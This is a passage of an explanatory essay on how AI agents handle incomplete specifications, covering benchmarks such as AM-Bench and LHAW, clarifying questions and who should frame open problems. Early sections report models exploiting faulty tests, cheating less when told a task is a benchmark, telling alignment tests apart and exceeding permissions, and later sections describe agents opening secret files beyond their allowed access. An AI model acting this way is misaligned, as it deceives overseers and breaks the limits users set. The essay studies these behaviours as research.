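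Newer models still cheat sometimes. In November, peralice ran an unfinished benchmark of tempting shortcuts and found cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). In one environment, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7% but barely affected Fable 5.1's. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary work.

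Telling a model not to exploit faulty tests only partly prevents it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model exploited the tests in 37.5% of attempts at impossible coding problems, and in 20% when the prompt told it not to.

### A correct proof of an easier theorem

Lean leaves much less room for cheating than a set of software tests, but it cannot protect against a badly stated problem. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the company Harmonic, gave its AI system Aristotle one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle proved the statement in Lean within hours.

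Problem 124 starts with a few whole numbers, say 3, 4 and 7, and a list of all their powers. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct entries in the list. The starting numbers must be chosen so that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

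The difficulty depends on whether the list includes the zeroth powers, which all equal 1. If it does, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and an old result called Brown's criterion applies. Under this criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries if the list is increasing, starts with 1, and has each later entry at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it. For the next entry, a, the powers of each starting number d already on the list add up to at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the earlier entries together add up to at least a − 1, as the criterion requires.

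The harder version leaves out the 1s and requires that the starting numbers have no common factor. Without the 1s, the sums are too small for this argument to work. Erdős and colleagues had posed the harder version, but in two later papers Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis", as Terence Tao put it in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. According to Tao, nobody noticed that this omission made the problem easy until Alexeev tried Aristotle on it.

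Nguyễn (2025) started a thread about the news, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean community's forum. There, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement before everyone "goes crazy". Alexeev believed his formal statement was faithful to the one on the problem's web page, and even slightly stronger, but the mistake was in Erdős's own wording. The AI helped mathematicians by exposing it. A surprisingly easy solution to an old problem is a good reason to check whether the problem was stated correctly.

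### Why not just write a better specification?

A more careful author would have avoided some of these mistakes, but economists who study contracts doubt that anyone can avoid them all. They call a contract incomplete when it does not specify the intended behaviour in every situation. Most contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything and a court cannot verify everything they do foresee.

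Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to the reward functions that developers use to train AI. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. A human worker whose contract mentioned only the boxes would still walk round the vase, because custom, law and common sense fill the gap. If a contract omits the vase, people can settle the question later. The robot has only its reward function, which is complete in the sense that it gives every outcome a score. Omitting the vase from that function therefore amounts to valuing it at zero, even though everybody cares about it.

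Measuring part of a job can also make the rest of it worse. In a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort between two duties, only one of which the employer can measure. A larger bonus for the measured duty draws effort away from the other, so a flat wage may work better than a bonus. Similarly, training an AI model only against software tests strongly rewards passing them but doesn't reward writing code that a maintainer would find acceptable.

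The comparison fits today's language models less well than it fits the robot, because their training text contains much about vases and how people judge those who break them. But the results on impossible coding problems suggest that this knowledge does not always determine a model's behavior.

### What can people do about it?

Better tests help, but they take more work than they appear to. When Luo and colleagues blocked an agent's access to the version history in one task, a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed the copy, new attempts produced an honest solution and no further leaks. AI could in principle write many of the missing tests, but *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes that coding agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak or no explicit checks of the result. In *Groundability,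 Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that even a weaker AI reviewer can potentially judge a stronger agent's code if it has results from decisive tests, but that producing such tests is the main bottleneck. A better test of the wrong objective also would not have helped the hospital, whose cost predictions were already good.

Using several measures makes it harder to score well while neglecting something important. FrontierCode, a recent coding benchmark, combines hidden tests with a list of quality requirements and a check for bad habits. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led its hardest section with a score of just 29.3%, according to Digital Applied (2026). But the measures need to miss different things. For example, hospital bills and insurance claims would both understate how sick a patient was if the patient could not get to a doctor.

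People can also review a random sample of the solutions. If 5% have a serious flaw, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed solution, since 0.95^59 is about 0.05. The reviewer still has to recognise the flaw, and METR's maintainers disagreed with their own projects' past decisions about a third of the time. Some errors show up only when many cases are compared. A doctor could have read the hospital's files one by one without noticing the racial disparity, which researchers found by comparing groups of patients with the same score.

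It is often more efficient to review the specification before anyone solves the problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 open Erdős problems to settle in Lean. Some had no formal statement, so Epoch AI generated one automatically, and Bloom, who runs the online collection of Erdős's problems, checked that each matched the original. This check requires someone with Bloom's knowledge, but only once per problem, however many attempts the models make.

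The most ambitious remedy is a model that works out what people meant. After a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But METR's *Notes* describe November 2026 research in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Staying within permitted limits is also easier to test than understanding a goal, because to check whether a model had understood what the hospital wanted, someone would first have had to notice that cost and need were different.

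## What do AI agents do when a task leaves something out?

People often give an AI agent a task without stating everything that matters, and the agent has to guess, search for the missing information or ask. To study this, researchers take a task that agents can already do with complete instructions, remove one piece of information or make it vague, and run the same agents on both versions. They score both runs against the original task, so the difference in scores shows how much the agents' performance depended on that information.

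Removing a detail from a task sometimes leaves a different but complete task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request to find all users, and an agent that returns everybody has followed its instructions. Pu and colleagues screen out such versions. In the remaining versions, an agent may still lose marks for missing a requirement that nobody gave it, so the scores measure what the user gets, not whether the agent behaved sensibly.

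### Unclear goals, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio and setting the permissions on a directory. Each task had a complete version and six damaged ones, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task was a request to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal was a request for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gave only the file's location.

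The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it instructions and carrying out its requests to use tools. They made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

A run counted as completed if the agent produced the required result by the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent broke none of the original restrictions, including any missing from the damaged version. Success required both. The last column gives the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the models processed.

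| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
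| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Making the goal ambiguous or leaving it out cut completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points. That overstates the harm in ordinary use, because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked and then waited did not complete the task. But the agents asked in only 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal and 13.2% of those with an ambiguous one. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent neither finished the task nor broke a rule in 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal, and in 57 of those 112 it also asked no questions.

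When the context was unclear, agents did not know, for instance, which of several data sources to trust. They used an average of 66,600 more tokens (about 62%) than with complete instructions, yet completion fell by 51.3 points. Much of the extra work was probably finding and comparing possible sources.

When constraints were unclear, task completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but they violated the original constraints in every task they completed.

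Success with complete instructions poorly predicted success with damaged ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models across the damaged versions.

### Why a broken constraint is hard to notice

When an agent breaks an unstated constraint, the user may not notice, because the agent may still deliver exactly what they expected. An unfinished task is easier to notice, and so is a long search, because it increases the bill.

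In one AM-Bench task, agents had to write a report from a website's access logs. The larger DeepSeek model produced twelve reports across two harnesses, half from the complete request and half from the one with ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but in five of the runs the agent had broken the access rules, for example by opening a debugging file that contained secrets. A user could have discovered this only from the record of the agent's actions, and someone who forgot to state a restriction is unlikely to check that record for breaches.

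The 4.7% compliance figure should be read cautiously, though, because the researchers did more than leave out a rule. In the complete version of the meeting task, the request banned using protected material, and the description of one tool warned that it "exposes protected credentials and is not needed". For the version with missing constraints, the researchers removed both the ban and the warning, and told the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". Given those instructions, a conscientious employee might well have opened the file. The agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the restrictions were stated, so the 4.7% figure is poor evidence that they disregard limits they know about.

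The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test, since it still told agents not to retrieve clearly secret material. Compliance fell to 46.6%, but the tool descriptions still made the restricted files sound like part of the job. The experiment does establish that these agents seldom asked about access to sensitive material. They asked a question in 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9% of runs with missing ones.

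### How much does asking help?

Nobody replied to the agents in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average result on the complete task. The estimated success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing. When constraints are missing, it rises from zero to only 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked. Both estimates are optimistic, since a real reply might not supply everything missing and an agent might break a rule before it asks.

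Pu and colleagues had a language model play the user and answer questions. They sorted the information in a task into goals, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context (such as jargon or business rules). Their constraints were mostly thresholds and methods, such as the definition of a "top" customer, whereas those in AM-Bench were mostly permissions. Leaving out a threshold tends to spoil the result itself, so a user is more likely to notice than when a permission is left out.

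To create incomplete versions of tasks, the researchers first had a language model split each task's instructions into pieces and rate how badly an agent would need each piece and how easily the agent could guess it. They then deleted one or two pieces and had agents try what remained. They called a version "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The final set has 285 versions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

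The versions come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark discussed above. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged across the models.

| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
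| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking the simulated user for the missing information recovered a little over half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany. The size of the losses is a poor guide to how often missing information causes failure in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately included many task versions that agents had always failed. The recovery figures are more informative, because the simulated user could always supply the information, yet agents often failed to get it or use it well.

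The models differed greatly in how often they asked clarifying questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas, 87% on TheAgentCompany and 81% on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50%, 32% and 0% of its attempts on the same benchmarks, and the judge was most likely to fault it for asking too little. On the coding tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. The other three models tested on those tasks asked in 12% of attempts or fewer, and none gained more than 4 percentage points.

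All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The harness, meaning the software around the model, also affects how often an agent asks. In AM-Bench, the larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of damaged runs in one harness, NullClaw, and 3.0% in another, OpenClaw. The researchers ran the Codex harness in a non-interactive mode with its approval requests turned off, which may have discouraged questions. A company that wants its agents to ask more may therefore be able to partly achieve this by changing the harness.

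An agent is also more likely to ask about an obvious gap than about vague wording. Pu and colleagues made the instructions for colouring a spreadsheet's headers less complete in several ways. The original gave the exact code for a sky blue, one version omitted the colour, and another asked for "a specific shade of blue". Across the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of versions with a deletion and 19.2% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a deletion may alert them to the gap.

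In AM-Bench, by contrast, agents succeeded less often with missing goals than with ambiguous ones. But they also asked questions more than twice as often when goals were missing, and when the estimate credits them for those questions, their success rate is higher with missing goals (36.6%) than with ambiguous ones (31.6%). When someone can answer the agent's questions, leaving a detail out may be better than describing it vaguely.

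### When is a question worth asking?

An agent that asked about everything would save its user little work. Pu and colleagues say that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs the disruption to the user, but they leave combining the two in one calculation to future work.

Suppose an agent's best guess about what the user wants has probability p of being wrong, and acting on a wrong guess causes a loss L. If the agent goes ahead, its expected loss is pL. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, the loss is instead c, which covers the user's time and the delay. The agent should therefore ask when pL > c.

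With more than two possibilities, let θ stand for what the user wants and a for what the agent does. The value of a reliable answer is then

min over a of E[loss(a, θ)] − E[min over a of loss(a, θ)].

The left-hand term is the expected loss from the best action the agent can choose without knowing θ. The right-hand term is the expected loss when the agent learns θ before choosing. If the same action is best whatever the user wants, the two terms are equal and asking has no value, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the user.

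Suppose the director of a town library tells an agent to publish the new opening hours and to "open late on Fridays". The agent is 90% sure that this means staying open into the evening rather than opening at noon. Publishing the wrong hours would cost £600, mostly for reprinting leaflets, while asking would cost £20 in the director's time and delay. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.1 × £600 = £60, which is more than £20, so the agent should ask. At these costs, it should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 20/600, or about 3%.

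Now suppose the director will check a draft before it goes to the printer, so a wrong guess costs only £30 to fix. The expected loss is £3, so the agent should write the draft and state its assumption at the top. Even if the two readings were equally likely, the expected loss would be £15, still less than the cost of asking. Making mistakes cheap to reverse can therefore remove the need for many questions.

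The reply may be wrong too. If the director answers in a hurry and is wrong 5% of the time, an agent that follows the reply has an expected loss of £30 instead of £60. The question then saves £30, which is still £20 more than it costs to ask. If the director is wrong 10% of the time, following the reply is no better than following the agent's original guess.

An agent can ask several questions in one interruption. If an interruption costs £20, a question worth £10 isn't worth asking alone, but three such questions are worth asking together. This has a limit, because a long list is harder to answer well. When Pu and colleagues had an AI judge look for faults in agents' questions, the most common fault was combining several questions in one.

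Models ask fewer questions when they are told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user across 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks. The model asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It got about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that it mostly dropped the less useful ones.

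The rule's weak point is that the agent has to estimate p. An agent that doesn't notice a gap in effect sets p to zero, so it won't ask however large the possible loss. This fits what happened with the missing constraints in AM-Bench. When the possible loss is very large, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate. If opening a file of credentials could cost £50,000 (another invented figure), a £20 question is worthwhile whenever the chance that the agent lacks permission is more than 1 in 2,500. An agent probably can't estimate so small a probability reliably, so it should need permission every time. Huang and colleagues likewise advise users to state which data and operations an agent may use before describing the result they want.

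#### Training an agent to ask useful questions

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to apply a version of this rule. From a given point in a conversation with a simulated user, the system continues the task several times with the agent asking a particular question, and several times with the agent carrying on as normal, which may include asking a question of its own choice. The value of the particular question is the average result of the first set minus that of the second. A second model, called the controller, learns to predict this value, and the finished agent asks the controller's highest-rated question only if its predicted value is above zero. Where a benchmark penalizes asking, the results already include the penalty.

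The researchers illustrate the idea with an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice, while asking which airline the traveller prefers would only reveal something about the traveller. In one comparison, the researchers steered training towards the questions that revealed most about the user. The agent did worse on two of the six tests than it had without any steering, by 3.3 and 2.0 points.

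A question's value also depends on the agent's ability to use the answer, which changes during training. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring the values as the agent improves. When the researchers stopped updating the controller after its initial training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

On a set of travel-planning tasks, CLEAT raised the model's score from 26.7% to 63.7%, while the best alternative method reached 50.5%. On another benchmark, the model's accuracy in judging whether instructions were incomplete rose from 65.7% to 84.0%. But it often failed to find out everything it needed, settling every required point in only 34.9% of tasks on a test with missing information. The model has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and the simulated users do not get bored or change their minds. These figures therefore show that the training method works better than the alternatives,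 but they don't measure how well an agent would serve real people.

### Questions that the user cannot answer

In all of these experiments, an answer existed before the agent asked. The simulated user in LHAW had a copy of the original task, and the estimates in AM-Bench assumed that a reply would restore it. The results therefore apply to tasks where a fact is missing or a phrase is ambiguous, and somebody knows the answer. They are weaker evidence about tasks whose goal is undecided or in dispute.

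For example, the library director has not yet chosen between attracting visitors and saving money. Under the rule above, a question would take little of the director's time, but the reply would be unreliable, so it may not be worth asking. Comparing draft timetables would take longer, but an agent can produce them with little effort, so this may often be a better use of the director's attention.

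In the dispute between parents and students, the agent can ask who is entitled to decide, since asking each group what it wants won't settle the matter. It can also ask which parts of the work don't depend on the outcome. For example, it might prepare the leaflet's layout while the two groups argue about Saturday mornings.

The simulated user in LHAW replied with something like "use your best judgement" whenever the agent asked about anything other than a deleted piece of information. This left the decision to the agent, which was harmless because the original task contained everything that affected the score. If a user had not decided on a goal, the same reply would let the agent choose it, and the user might not realise.

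### What happens on messier work?

Much real work never had a complete specification, so researchers cannot measure how open it is by deleting a sentence from one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR instead counted how many of 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty and limited resources, were present in each task. The count covers more than incomplete specification, but it lets researchers compare tidier and messier tasks that take a human expert the same amount of time.

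According to figures quoted in *The length of horizons*, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. But agents were improving at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors, and none had more than 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so extending the result to that kind of work goes well beyond the data.

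The figures also come from models released by early 2025. The essay *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examines newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, on METR's tasks. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score. Hardly any of these helped explain which tasks were unexpectedly difficult for the models. The essay's author still believes models are much better at some kinds of work than others, and suspects the tasks were too alike to show it, since a computer can grade all of them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls its tasks "self-contained and well-specified" and notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

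METR has since tested agents on more open-ended work. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker where a task required strategic judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that rapid gains continued on work that a computer can check. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

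Designing an evaluation is close to framing a problem, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what would count as a good result. A model could fail at it through poor judgement, or because it did not know what METR already had and still needed, which a well-chosen question might fix. To tell which was the cause, METR could give the models and capable outsiders the same brief, let both question its staff, and compare their designs.

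## Should people frame open problems, and are they better at it?

Proposals to leave the framing of open problems to people tend to conflate two claims, that people frame these problems better than AI models do and that people have the right to frame them regardless of who does it better. Experiments can test the first claim, at least for a particular model and kind of problem, though the answer can change with the next release. The second claim needs a different kind of support, because experiments can't settle who has the right to decide, for example, what a town library is for.

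### Do language models help designers reframe problems?

*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model helps people reframe problems. It explains reframing with the example of office workers who complain that the elevators are slow. If faster elevators would be unsafe, a designer might treat the problem as a tedious wait and improve the waiting area instead.

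The study recruited 456 people with design experience through crowdsourcing platforms and kept 280 after quality checks. Each participant received one of three problems, such as a growing office whose staff can no longer agree on where to have lunch together. Some worked alone. The rest used GPT-4o, the best public model in August 2024. Each of them pressed a button for ready-made frames, chatted freely with the model, or followed a nine-step method with suggestions from the model. Everyone wrote two frames and picked a favourite. Fifteen participants who had done well in a quiz on reframing then rated the favourites without knowing how each one had been written. They gave high marks to a frame that turned choosing a lunch spot into a game with points for joining in. They rated a rota as useful but not novel.

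Participants who used GPT-4o produced frames that were no more novel or useful than those of people who worked alone, and how they used it made no significant difference. Of the 218 who used the model, 93 reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas were not novel. One wrote that the model "doesn't understand 'why' the lunchtime culture is important".

The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it is evidence against a large benefit from GPT-4o. It is much weaker evidence that people frame better than models, because nobody compared the designers' frames with frames GPT-4o produced alone. If the model's frames had been as good as the designers', adding the model might not have made a difference either. The researchers also removed participants after assigning them to groups, including anyone who had the model but did not use it, so the groups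 were no longer fully random.

Shin and colleagues conclude that the model widened the gap between stronger and weaker designers. Among those who used it, people who had done well in the quiz wrote frames 12.5% more novel than the others'. There was no significant gap among the people who worked alone, but there were only 62 of them, so a gap of the same size could easily have failed to reach significance.

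### Who asks better questions?

Framing often begins with a question, and on one measure AI was already ahead of people in 2024. *Open and closed-ended problem solving in humans and AI* (Raz, Reiter-Palmon and Kenett, 2024) reports three studies that used a task in which people think up unusual questions. In the first, with 89 people, those who asked more complex questions also tended to think of more original uses for an object, but they were no better at riddles. In the second, 100 people also worked on an open-ended problem, and those who asked more complex questions tended to give better solutions. The correlation was 0.29, so the complexity of people's questions accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the quality of their solutions.

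For the third study, the researchers gave the same tasks to 100 AI agents. The agents' questions were more complex and more creative than people's. The agents also solved more riddles, and their solutions to the open-ended problem were better, though no more original. We may learn less from 100 agents than from 100 people if the agents all run on the same model, and the answers to these questions had no consequences for anyone. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that open questions are a human speciality.

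A model can ask sensible questions that add little to what people would have asked anyway. Salıkutluk (2024), in *Human Problem-Solving with Interactive Artificial Intelligence*, studied guesstimation, the estimation of an unknown quantity from incomplete information. A typical problem was to estimate how many people in Brazil use music streaming services. Six people thought aloud while solving such problems, and they often got stuck because they could not find a related question that was easier to answer. One person did find an easier question and looked up the weight of a woman when they could not look up the weight of a female student.

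Salıkutluk gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, fifteen substitutions of this kind as examples and had it suggest more. When 23 people saw pairs containing one human suggestion and one from GPT-3, they correctly identified GPT-3's 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In the main experiment, 40 people answered six questions each, three with the tool and three without. Nineteen of the 40 were more accurate with it, and neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly. Some participants said the tool suggested things they had already thought of. A stronger model than GPT-3, which is very old by 2026 standards, would not automatically fix this, because a tool that better imitates ordinary human suggestions offers less to someone who can already think of them.

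People have weaknesses of their own in finding problems. *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) collects several from earlier research. People consider only a few possibilities at a time, obey constraints that nobody set (as in the match puzzle), favour evidence for what they already assume and, in organisations, rush to a solution. Sabbah and Li propose that models should widen the search for possible problems while people keep the final judgement. They illustrate this with cases from product development and social innovation, but the paper is conceptual and does not test whether this division of work finds better problems.

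### Can the models of late 2026 choose what to research?

Researchers use the term "research taste" for judgement about which problems to pursue and how to pursue them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* calls the first strategic taste and the second tactical taste.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem. The model designed an experiment, a standard coding agent ran it, and the model interpreted the result and decided what to try next. It repeated this until it had used 40 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, or 120 hours had passed. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the model with the best expert attempt on each task.

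Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably beat the best expert attempts, but by an uncertain margin. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not accelerated in the same way.

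So the best model now outperforms specialists at a large part of research that many people would have called open-ended. But someone else chose the goal, and a score showed how well each attempt met it. Designing an experiment involves framing on a small scale, because each experiment needs a question, but it doesn't include deciding whether the whole project is worth doing.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to that decision. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents in four areas, including code generation and machine learning systems, with what human researchers in those areas went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human communities, mainly in turning a community's research directions into the concrete approaches it pursues, and less in finding those directions. This weakens the case for having people set the direction and leave the details to AI. However,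 scoring agents by agreement with published papers rewards following the field, so an agent with a brilliant but unfashionable idea would score badly.

In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark in which a model chooses between pairs of AI safety research proposals. It has 92 pairs, each labeled with the preference of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. The human experts' first impressions agreed with other researchers' preferences just 53% of the time, but agreement rose after the experts discussed and revised their ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so the benchmark cannot show whether people would have written better ones.

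The most realistic test took place at Epoch AI, the group that runs FrontierMath. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

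These faults matter a lot for framing, because the first version of a problem is often the wrong one, and a model that rates its own version above a better one is unlikely to replace it. But Epoch's staff already know what the organisation has done and what it values, while the models had to gather that context, so some of their failures may reflect missing information rather than poor judgement. The gap may also close, since the best score rose by 17 points in a month.

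This evidence, together with METR's finding that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful, suggests that experienced specialists still choose and plan research in their own field better than the best models do. It doesn't show that people in general are better at framing problems. The typical manager doesn't have an Epoch researcher's experience and may never have been trained to frame problems. None of these studies compares such a person with a model from late 2026, and the model could plausibly do better.

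### What makes a problem wicked?

The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that public policy problems differ in kind from those of science and engineering. They called policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky or vicious rather than evil, and listed ten properties that distinguish them.

Some of the ten properties of wicked problems resemble the ways in which designing a house failed Simon's criteria. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, no complete list of possible solutions, and no rule for when to stop. Planners also cannot learn by trial and error as a chess player can. They cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then undo its effects, which continue to appear for decades.

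Other properties come from the people involved. A wicked problem has several possible explanations, and the choice of explanation determines the remedy. Rittel and Webber gave the example of street crime, which people blame on causes such as too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity. If visits to the town library have fallen, the cause may be its hours, the bus service or the noise. A director who asks for a new timetable has already picked an explanation. Solutions to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and people judge them by their own interests and values. Finally, the planner "has no right to be wrong". Unlike scientists, who aren't blamed when a hypothesis fails, planners must answer for what they do to other people's lives.

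Sabbah and Li use a later definition, under which a wicked problem is a complex, ill-structured one with highly uncertain causes and outcomes. A model that predicted outcomes well enough could tame a problem that was wicked only in this sense. On Rittel and Webber's account, better predictions would help with the motorway, but they would not settle whose judgement of it counts or who must answer for it.

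### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Suppose a worker at the library's front desk knows that the last bus leaves at ten past seven and that many evening visitors come in to keep warm. Neither fact is in the visitor statistics, so a model given only those statistics could easily frame the problem badly.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a general argument of this kind in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples was a shipper who made a living filling empty space on tramp steamers. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics, so decisions should be left to the people on the spot.

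But a language model can interview the assistant instead of relying on statistics, and it can interview everyone else on the staff the same afternoon, which a busy director may never get round to doing. When people cannot say what they know until they see a proposal that ignores it, the model can show them a draft. It will not learn everything, since staff who fear for their jobs may keep quiet and the bus company may change its timetable next month. But anyone framing the problem other than the assistant, including the director, would face the same obstacles.

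Local knowledge is therefore a good reason to consult the people who have it, but it justifies letting a person frame the problem only if that person knows something important that a model could not find out with reasonable effort. This will often be true today. The argument would fail if a model framed every problem better than any person, because it could do so only if it had already obtained that knowledge.

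### Can a model know what people want?

Another argument is that the people who want a problem solved define what counts as success. If this means only that people know their own preferences best, it is a special case of the argument from local knowledge, and it would no longer hold if a model could predict those preferences well enough.

The argument is stronger if people's preferences determine which goal is right. Someone who could predict a neighbour's vote perfectly would still have no right to cast it. There may also be no existing preference to predict. As Fourati and colleagues argued, people sometimes form their standard of success while comparing the options, so whoever selects the options can influence the standard. If a model could lead the library's director to endorse either more visitors or lower costs by showing different drafts, the endorsement would be poor evidence that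 the model had found the right goal.

Even complete knowledge of everyone's preferences may not determine a goal for a group. Suppose students, parents and staff each have one vote on the library's board and rank three options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Evenings | Saturday mornings | No extra hours |
| Parents | Saturday mornings | No extra hours | Evenings |
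| Staff | No extra hours | Evenings | Saturday mornings |

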